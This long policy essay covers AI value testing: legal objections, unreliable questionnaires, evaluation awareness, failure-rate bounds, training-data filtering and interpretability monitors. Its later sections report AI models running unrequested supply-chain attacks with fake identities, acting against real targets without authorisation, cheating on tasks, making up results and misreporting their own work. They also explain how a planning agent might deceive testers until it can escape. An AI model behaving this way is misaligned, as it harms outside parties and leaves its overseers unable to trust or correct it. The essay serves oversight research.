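A government that can certify a model's values can write its own side of a political argument into the standard, as China and the United States have both done. China's list of forbidden content includes harming the national image, and the US order on federal purchasing uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma.

Testing only for neutrality would still carry the danger, because somebody has to decide which questions are open to reasonable disagreement. An official who disliked the evidence on vaccines or climate change could declare those questions open and fail any model that treated them as settled.

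Companies already have much of the power to set AI models' values. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) criticize developers for writing their models' rules with too little public input or scrutiny. Voters can at least remove a government that sets a bad standard. But users who dislike one company's model can try another, whereas a compulsory test would shape every model on the market, so a mistaken or self-serving public standard would be harder to escape than a private one.

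### The free-speech argument in American law

A compulsory value test would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits how American governments may regulate speech. The test could require official approval before publication, favour some viewpoints over others, and make people say things they don't believe, and courts are suspicious of rules that do any of these.

Film licensing provides a useful precedent. New York once required a licence to show a film and could refuse to license films it considered "sacrilegious". The Supreme Court struck down that ground for refusal in *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), holding that the state had no legitimate interest in protecting religious doctrines from attack. A rule against releasing "ideologically biased" models would be open to much the same objection. Saying that it only wanted balance would not help the government. In *Moody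 v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Court's majority wrote that a state may not alter private speech to achieve its own idea of the right mix of views.

One reply is that a model's output isn't anybody's speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. That was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and it may not help much against companies that train their models on detailed written principles, since they can say that the answers reflect their editorial choices. Users can also claim a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

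A better reply is that much of what people fear from AI agents is conduct. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or extortion just because the offender used words. A test of whether an agent steals data, or lies to a customer about a payment, would be much easier to defend than a test of its views on immigration. But relying on this reply means dropping the part of the proposal that tests opinions.

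The government also has more freedom when it is the customer, which helps to explain why the American order covers only what federal agencies buy. Even then, it cannot freely use a contract to control what the company says elsewhere. The government can often require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, so it might make companies publish their models' values without judging those values. But this also carries some legal risk. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to report the results of a hacking test would probably be easier to defend, because the company would be reporting a fact rather than a position on a political controversy.

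### Tests that freeze moral views

People's moral views change, sometimes because they realise they were wrong. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. A model that told a gay man there was nothing wrong with him might have failed a value test based on English law or majority opinion in 1960. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality because we may be making similar errors.

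Books and laws also preserve old opinions, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) notes that people have long worried about technology locking in values and relationships of authority. A value test could preserve old opinions more effectively than a book, because developers would train their models to pass it and millions of people would then ask those models for advice or for help with essays and speeches. If the authority updated the test by surveying the public, it would partly be measuring opinions that the old test had helped to form.

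The obvious remedy is to revise the test regularly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, and that institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He wants the people a system affects to be able to contest those decisions. This is sensible, but it makes the problem of power worse, because each new government could rewrite an easily revised standard to suit itself. A short list of rules that rarely change would limit that danger, but they should be rules that people are unlikely to regret.

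### Testing only for widely condemned conduct

The authority could test only for a few things that nearly everyone condemns, such as helping to plan a murder or deceiving a user to steal from them. Gabriel considers human rights a promising source for such a list. People support them for different reasons, and he cites work that finds justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. A Muslim and an atheist, for example, can have different reasons for agreeing that an AI system should not help to torture someone.

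The list has to stay short to keep that support. Gabriel notes that people widely accept rights not to be harmed, but these rights only prohibit actions. Rights to goods such as healthcare would give a model more guidance on what to do, but they have less support around the world. A short list therefore leaves out most of what people mean by "values". It would not cover how a model should discuss abortion, and a model could pass the test while being unfair or useless.

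Even a short list of forbidden acts includes some that people disagree about. Almost everyone condemns lying to a customer about a refund, but many people would accept a lie that protects someone from a violent partner. The drafters could exclude such cases by describing the forbidden act narrowly, for example as "telling the user that a task is complete when it is not". That makes it easier to judge whether a system has broken the rule, but it leaves out any harmful lie that the drafters did not think of.

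### Taking the standard from enacted law

Kolt and colleagues propose using law as a source of values for AI. In a democracy, people who disagree about morality have already argued over the law and accepted a procedure for making it. Courts have also worked out what many of its terms mean in particular cases, and no one has done the same for an instruction like "be fair". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already take a step in this direction. The risks they cover include actions by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them.

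That wording is useful because a model is not a legal person and does not commit crimes in the ordinary sense. But it does not fully solve the problem of intent, because whether taking someone's property is theft usually depends on what the taker intended, and it is unclear how to apply this to a model. Testers could look only at what the model did and what information it had, but that would be a new rule based on theft law, and somebody would have to enact it.

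The authority would also have to choose whose law to use. Suppose a woman in Texas asks a model about abortion pills. The developer is in California and the server is in Oregon. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the law where the server is, where the developer or user is, and where the people affected are. Here these could lead to different answers. A test for theft or extortion would have this problem much less often, because nearly every country forbids them.

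A test based on law also doesn't cover good behaviour in general, since it is usually legal to lie to a friend or flatter someone into a bad decision. Kolt and colleagues accept this, calling legal alignment a "lower bound". A more serious problem is that law can be unjust, as England's was in 1960, or undemocratic, as China's content rules are. The argument from legitimacy works only where people can criticise and replace the lawmakers, and a model should be free to help them do so. The test should therefore penalise a model for breaking the law but not for arguing against it.

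### Letting citizens write the rules

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public directly. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained.

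Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

They kept statements that scored above about 0.72, which is the score when roughly 85% of each group agrees. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. For example, if the larger group contains two thirds of the participants, a statement supported by 95% of that group and 50% of the smaller one has 80% support overall. It still fails, because its score is only 0.475.

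The researchers turned the chosen statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

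The public's model also matched the survey answers of every American political group less well than the company's model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. So a value test that compared models with public opinion would have scored the model trained on the company's rules higher than the one trained on the public's. People may want a model to be impartial even on questions where they have strong views, which is a good reason not to use opinion surveys as the standard.

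The experiment showed an encouraging amount of agreement. On the typical statement, the share of votes in favour differed from the share against by 75 percentage points. But it is easy to agree that a chatbot should be respectful, and the participants never had to say which principle should take priority when two conflicted. The researchers also made many of the decisions, such as setting the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They did not directly measure whether the model followed its new principles.

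Even with a better design, drafting by citizens does not require everyone to agree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose also govern everyone else. A sample of a thousand people has no authority to bind a country, so a legislature would still have to adopt what they wrote. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's published rules with the views of over 1,000 people around the world and found that they largely agreed. OpenAI made some changes where the two differed, but the company decided which ones.

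### Holding companies to their own rules

The least intrusive option is to let each developer write its own rules and test whether its models follow them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to criticise the company's approach. An independent evaluator could check a model against the document without judging whether the rules are good. The government would not have to take a political position, and customers could compare what different companies promise.

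Testing a model against its developer's own rules leaves the content of those rules to the developer. As with compliance audits, a company with lax rules could pass easily, and a model that followed a bad rule would score better than one that broke it. The company can also improve its score by changing the rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reported that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system had the previous May. It acknowledged that policy changes might explain some of the difference, but believed most of it came from better training. An outside evaluator could separate the two effects by testing both models against both versions of the rules.

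### What remains of the case for a values test

Testers can state some rules of conduct precisely enough for a test, but not "society's values" as a whole. The rules are mainly those against visible acts that people with very different beliefs condemn. Theft, extortion and lying to a user about completed work are good candidates. Opinions on Taiwan or abortion are unsuitable, as is "fairness" until somebody specifies what it requires in a particular setting.

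An authority would have a reasonable claim to enforce such rules if an elected legislature had enacted them after a public debate, perhaps starting from a draft by citizens. The officials who run the test should not be able to add to the list, and a developer whose model fails should be able to challenge the result in court. The law should expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it. Outside the list, the authority could justify at most checking whether companies keep their published promises, and courts in the United States might strike down even a duty to publish them.

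This would leave private companies to decide how their models talk about politics, religion and sex. People who want value tests because they distrust those companies may find that unsatisfying. But the alternative is to let a government make those decisions for every model, and none of the procedures considered here adequately justifies giving it that power.

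## Whether a test can reveal a system's values

Suppose a legislature has agreed on a short list of forbidden conduct, such as theft and lying about completed work. An authority can use the list to decide which models to release only if its test measures whether a model follows the rules and the model behaves the same way after release. Researchers have found problems with both conditions.

### Answers that change with the format

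Researchers often give language models the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier researchers had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. The models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed depending on how researchers forced the choice, when the statements were paraphrased, and when the models could reply in their own words, as they do with ordinary users.

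*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) measured how large such changes can be. The researchers gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of format often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the countries' answers. A tester could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different country by reordering the options. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers used the setting that makes output most repeatable and averaged three runs.

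Researchers found similar problems in a test that didn't mention values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as an individualist version and a collectivist one, and the models then judged the pairs. On the study's measure, asking a model to explain its reasoning before judging had an effect of 0.770 on its preference between a long-term and a short-term outlook, but only 0.015 on its preference about hierarchy. Some apparent values are therefore much more stable than others, and a tester has to check each one.

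Adding a single answer option can change what a test appears to show about a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries on a scale with no neutral answer and also found unequal preferences. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it every time. The model may only have learned that neutral answers are safe, so this result doesn't establish that it values all lives equally. If a hospital used the model to allocate scarce beds, the model would have no neutral option, and the test without a neutral answer might better predict what it would do.

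These results are also a problem for an authority that wants models to match a population's opinions. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as answers from different countries were from each other. After software had optimised the instructions, the models' answers were still 1.94 times as far away. The researchers also could not reliably infer a country's or a model's full cultural profile from one or two of its six dimensions, so testing for a few values gives little information about the rest.

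*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), however, defends the use of the Political Compass Test by citing work by Rozado, who found that models' political leanings kept the same direction across different questionnaires. Both findings could be right. Suppose a model has a 65% chance of giving the left-leaning answer to each of the 62 statements, and its answers under one wording are independent of its answers under another. It would give about 40 left-leaning answers under any wording, so its lean would look stable, but its answers to the same statement under two wordings would match only about 55% of the time.

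A questionnaire may therefore be good enough to show that a model leans left, but not to justify failing it over one answer or a narrowly missed pass mark. The models in the 2025 study are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Khan and colleagues do not think their results make such tests fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and that others try to overturn the findings. An authority could adopt both practices and publish how much a model's score varies with the wording.

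### When a model recognises a test

Staged tasks avoid some of these problems because testers watch what a model does. But a model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Tests can contain many clues about who is running them. In April 2026, UK AISI described placing an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

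OpenAI looks for evaluation awareness partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for passages in which the model considers how someone will grade or reward it. Reading the chain of thought can detect awareness only when the model writes it down.

The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported that the two performed similarly on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. His suspicion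 is reasonable, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

Evaluation awareness, where a model notices that it is being tested, isn't misbehaviour in itself, since the model may act as it would have anyway. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary might attack them more freely than it would attack real people. When testers see signs of awareness, they know the result is less reliable, but often not whether it makes the model look better or worse than it is.

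One way to reduce the problem is to test the model on real work. In what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, researchers take real conversations with a model already in use and have the new model respond instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI did this with its own employees' coding tasks. In about 1 in 400 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results.

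Tests that reuse real users' past conversations should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. They also measure how often a fault would occur in ordinary work, which a scenario designed to elicit misbehaviour cannot do. But they reflect what people asked of an older model. If customers give a more capable model longer tasks and more access, it will have opportunities to misbehave that the old conversations did not contain.

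### How much a clean record proves

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, testers can miss a rare fault. If GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves in 1 in 400 tasks, a tester who tries 100 similar tasks has about a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A simple rule shows how high the failure rate could be after a clean record. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without any misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher value would make the clean record less likely still:

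(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures daily. This might be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are attacks on hospitals. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

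The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent observations. The bound is then about 10%, even though all 3,000 runs were clean.

Evaluation awareness breaks the rule in a more serious way. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests, always behaves well in those, and never suspects a test in ordinary use. Only the other (1 − r) × n trials provide any information about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The bound becomes

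p ≈ 3/((1 − r) × n)

The table applies this to 3,000 clean trials and 10 million uses a day.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative trials | Upper bound on failure rate in use | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% | About 1 million |
| All | 0 | No limit | No limit |

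Running more tests helps in every row except the last. But testers do not know which row applies, because they cannot count how often a model recognises that it is being tested without mentioning this in its output.

The rule also applies only to the kinds of situations testers tried. GPT-6 Astra never overstepped in OpenAI's hacking test, but it attacked software suppliers in UK AISI's simulation. OpenAI could not have predicted those attacks by repeating its own test, however many times. Six days after publishing the model's system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

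### Systems that may be impossible to test safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of some future systems. Their article in *Science* concerns "long-term planning agents", systems that choose actions according to how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. The argument has five steps:

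1. A sufficiently capable planner will usually achieve more of its goal if people cannot interrupt or correct it, so it has an incentive to deceive them and escape their control.
2. It can also work out that misbehaving while people can still stop it would be self-defeating, so it behaves well until it has a real opportunity to escape.
3. A test either gives the system a real opportunity or does not.
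4. If the opportunity is real, the test is unsafe, because the system might take it.
5. If the opportunity is not real and the system can tell, its good behaviour shows nothing about what it would do with a real one.

If all this is right, no test of such a system can be both safe and informative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

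Testers have already faced a mild version of this problem with existing models. In the July incident at UK AISI, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. UK AISI attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Real targets made that test both informative and unsafe. The institute later tested Astra in a simulation, where nobody outside could get hurt, but the model may have detected that the targets were fake.

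The argument's weakest point, at least for today's models, is its assumption that a system will plan patiently and wait for the right moment to misbehave. OpenAI attributes Sol's misbehaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading users' instructions too permissively. An overeager model has no reason to wait, so ordinary tests can catch it. This doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues, who were writing about more capable systems, but it is a good reason to keep testing current models.

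A system might also be unable to tell real opportunities from imitations reliably enough to avoid exposure. If it mistakes just 1 test in 100 for a real opportunity, and always acts when it does, 500 independent tests have a 99% chance of exposing it. It could avoid this by acting only when it is almost certain, but then it would also miss many real opportunities. That would make it less dangerous, though not safe, because one successful escape might be enough. How well the tests work depends largely on whether testers can improve their imitations as fast as models improve at recognising them, and so far the trend in evaluation awareness isn't encouraging.

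Testers could also study weaker versions of a system that are not yet capable of hiding anything. This would help only if the tendencies they find carry over to the stronger version, which developers can't assume, since a newer model sometimes behaves worse than the one before it. Examining a model's internal workings might eventually get around the dilemma, because testers would no longer have to rely only on the model's behavior.

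The proposed ban would be hard to put into practice, because officials would have to decide which systems are "sufficiently capable" before anyone could build or test them. Controlling resources would probably mean thresholds for chips or training compute, which are poor measures of how dangerous a model is. There is still a strong reason to act before development. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that a dangerous model still exists after its developer decides not to release it. Someone could steal it, or the company could release it by accident.

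### Faults that tests have found

Despite these limits, testers keep finding important faults. In one of the clearest public examples, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, although these targets were outside its task. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

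The difference between Astra and Sol is probably not due to chance. If both had the same number of runs, they needed at least 48 each to produce both percentages, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with only 48 runs each, two models equally likely to attack would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs were independent.

It is harder to say what the attacks reveal about the model's inclinations. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. The vague reply could explain this behaviour, so the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that list,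 which is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

The programmer Simon Willison found the July incident "entirely unsurprising", given that UK AISI had provided internet access and disabled the classifiers. People could make a similar point about the Astra test, where the classifiers were also off, but their absence explains only why nothing blocked the attacks, not why a model attempted attacks that nobody had requested. Classifiers are normally on when customers use the model, so the Astra test overstates how often customers would see a completed attack, but it is still useful evidence about what the safeguards have to stop.

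OpenAI's tests had more favourable results. OpenAI reported that in realistic browsing and office environments, Astra was much less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI also recorded fewer serious flags for Astra in another set of simulated tasks. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in the subject, but the figures come from OpenAI.

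| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a hard hacking task | 0% | 56% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in simulated tasks | 34 in 54,218 tasks | 73 |
| UK AISI: completes an unrequested supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra does better in the first two rows and Sol in the third. Even within OpenAI's simulated tasks, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol but received fewer misalignment flags overall. An authority would learn more from separate results for each kind of misconduct than from a single score for "values", which would hide these differences.

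Testers sometimes discover a fault while looking for something else. METR, a non-profit evaluator, was trying to estimate the length of coding task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Transformer reports that METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement of capability. But the same data were very informative about whether the model follows rules when breaking them would help it succeed.

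A developer's own tests can also stop a release. In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name.

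GPT-6.1 was also more capable at complex tasks. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles without exceeding its permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If persistence and overstepping tend to increase together, a developer that tests only whether its models finish tasks may make them behave worse without noticing. This is a strong practical argument for testing behaviour as well as capability.

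OpenAI evidently took these results seriously, since it gave up a planned product because of them. But the company set its own standard for release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. In the lines that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that led it to hold back GPT-6.1. The new model's fault may be much milder, but nobody outside the company can judge that without comparable figures for both models and the limit that OpenAI applied.

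### Disqualifying a model and certifying one

Behaviour tests can therefore disqualify a model, but they cannot certify that its values are good. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden tendency to deceive their users, and that a test catches 30% of these and wrongly fails 1% of the other 900. Of the 39 models that fail, 30 have the tendency, so a failure raises the probability that a model has it from 10% to 77%. Of the 961 that pass, 70 have it, so a pass lowers the probability only to about 7%. If those 70 passed because they detected that they were being tested, repeating the test would not help.

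An authority should check why a model failed a test before blocking its release. An odd answer format or an ambiguous instruction might have caused the failure, or the model might have thought its targets were imaginary. Testers can repeat the task with different wording and read the records of what the model did. The developer should be able to see the evidence and propose another explanation. If the model still lies to its user or attacks strangers under several fair versions of the task, the authority has good grounds to block its release.

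If a model fails a test, the developer will probably retrain it until it passes, which may fix its behaviour in that test and little else. The authority would therefore need new tests that the developer has not seen. Even these would mostly cover known kinds of fault. UK AISI used information from earlier incidents when it assessed Astra, and it calls the detection of entirely new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

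A narrower kind of certificate could still be useful. Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. If testers replayed 3,000 independent customer requests and found no case in which the agent lied about a payment, they could report a failure rate of at most about 0.1% for that version of the model, doing that job under test conditions. The shop could compare this with the error rate of its human staff and decide whether to use the agent for refunds, but it would have no basis for giving the same agent control of its computer network.

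## Limiting what a system knows, and requiring that people understand it

Because behaviour tests cannot certify that a model is safe, some proposals rely on them less. A developer could filter the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that the model's inclinations and its users' intentions matter less. Or the law could bar developers from training or releasing a model that people do not understand well enough. Both proposals are called limits on understanding, but only the first limits what the model itself understands. A developer can filter training data without knowing how the model works, but would need that knowledge to meet the legal requirement.

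### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

A developer has three main ways to prevent its model from explaining how to make a virus spread more easily.

| Method | When the developer does it | What happens to the knowledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After pre-training | It stays in the model, which declines to share it | Clever prompts or a little retraining can bring it out |
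| Unlearning | After pre-training | The developer trains the model to suppress it | Retraining often recovers it quickly |
| Data filtering | Before pre-training | The model never learns most of it | Someone can supply it later, and filters also discard useful text |

Unlearning is often no more thorough than refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which later training typically added a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and left the abilities underneath. Someone who has the weights can undo existing unlearning techniques within several hundred steps of further training, each of which adjusts the weights once.

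Developers already filter their training data, though often for other reasons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection removed personal data and sexual content but deferred filters for particular harms to later models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had explained exactly what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result. A law could require developers to publish at least these details.

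### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several versions of the same model from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

A program first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. Under the strict filter, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Under the looser filter, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final phase and cleared almost half of them. This small model used less than 1% of the computing that went into training, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost among the difficulties of filtering.

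To measure the effect, the researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

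The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pre-training. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protections added after pre-training, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

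Ten thousand steps of retraining is still not much for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which anyone could rent for a few hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, but think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. That is plausible, though they did not test it. The harmless set of documents and questions they used cost its makers over $200,000, and a dangerous set would need rarer expertise.

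Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the summaries. An agent with web search might therefore recover much of what its developer removed. The researchers argue that a person could use the same search engine without the model. That is a good reply for a single fact, but it is weaker when a model can combine twenty papers that a novice couldn't follow. Another technique, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, and it stopped models from using the summaries. But no defence they tested worked when a model was both retrained and given a summary.

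The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and answered factual questions. The laboratory trial with novices showed that a model can answer such questions correctly without enabling someone to make a virus.

Filtering seems much less effective for behaviour than for facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with crime, without any precise knowledge. If so, developers who use filtering to limit a model's abilities still need to test how it tends to behave.

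### Newer results and controls on biological data

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they interrupted ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Training their one-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one on medical text then took over 20 times as much of that text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as models grew.

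*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a similar trend for ordinary filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering weakened larger models more than smaller ones in the filtered subject. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger.

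*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses the problem of filters that remove too much. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. For example, a history of medicine may include a paragraph about a toxin. Filtering individual tokens lets a developer remove that paragraph and keep the rest of the document.

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers have relied mainly on filtering the training data. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. ESM3-open's excluded a large set of viral proteins. It is still unclear whether the results from language models apply to these systems. An attacker could also retrain them on the missing sequences, many of which have been public for years.

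The main reason to control data as well as models is that an attacker with the right data could teach a model what filtering had kept out. Biosecurity researchers have proposed grading biological data by risk, much as laboratories grade pathogens. Nearly all of it would stay open, but only vetted researchers could use the most sensitive part, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread between people. This would do little about data that is already public. But if good training material is the attacker's main obstacle, restricting new data would keep filtering effective for longer. Small laboratories and those in poorer countries would probably find it hardest to get permission, so the restricted category should stay narrow.

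### Keeping tests and oversight out of training

Developers could also train models without material about how people test and monitor AI systems. A model trained on descriptions of a particular test may recognise it, and one trained on descriptions of a monitor's weaknesses may be better at avoiding it. Some test designers already put a unique string of characters in their documents so that developers can find and exclude them. Excluding this material would also ease the conflict over secrecy, because testers could publish their methods for criticism while developers kept them out of training. The approach would work only for developers that cooperated.

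One objection is that a capable system could work out the missing information. UK AISI's agent identified the institute from clues in its surroundings, and the filtered models in Deep Ignorance easily used facts they were given. The general idea that somebody may be checking is also impossible to filter out, because it appears in writing as varied as spy novels and guides to tax audits. The proposal is more promising for withholding details, much as schools keep exam questions secret even though students know that exams exist.

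The filter would also hinder safety work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A model without information about monitoring would be poor at helping to improve it. A developer could supply that information to the model doing this work when needed, and leave it out of the models customers use.

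### What people can see inside a model

Requiring people to understand a model makes sense only if they can learn something about it beyond its behaviour. Interpretability researchers study the patterns of activity inside a model as it works. Developers can apply this research by training an activation classifier, a small program that recognises patterns accompanying particular kinds of misconduct.

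OpenAI runs such classifiers on every token that its most capable models produce in training and tests involving tools. A classifier that wrongly flagged one token in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms for every billion tokens, so automated investigators check the flags first. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

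Researchers can also change what a model does by altering its internal activity. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a "back door", a trigger that made a model misbehave nearly every time. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity cut the rate of misbehavior to less than 5%. The researchers had planted this back door themselves, and finding an unknown one is much harder.

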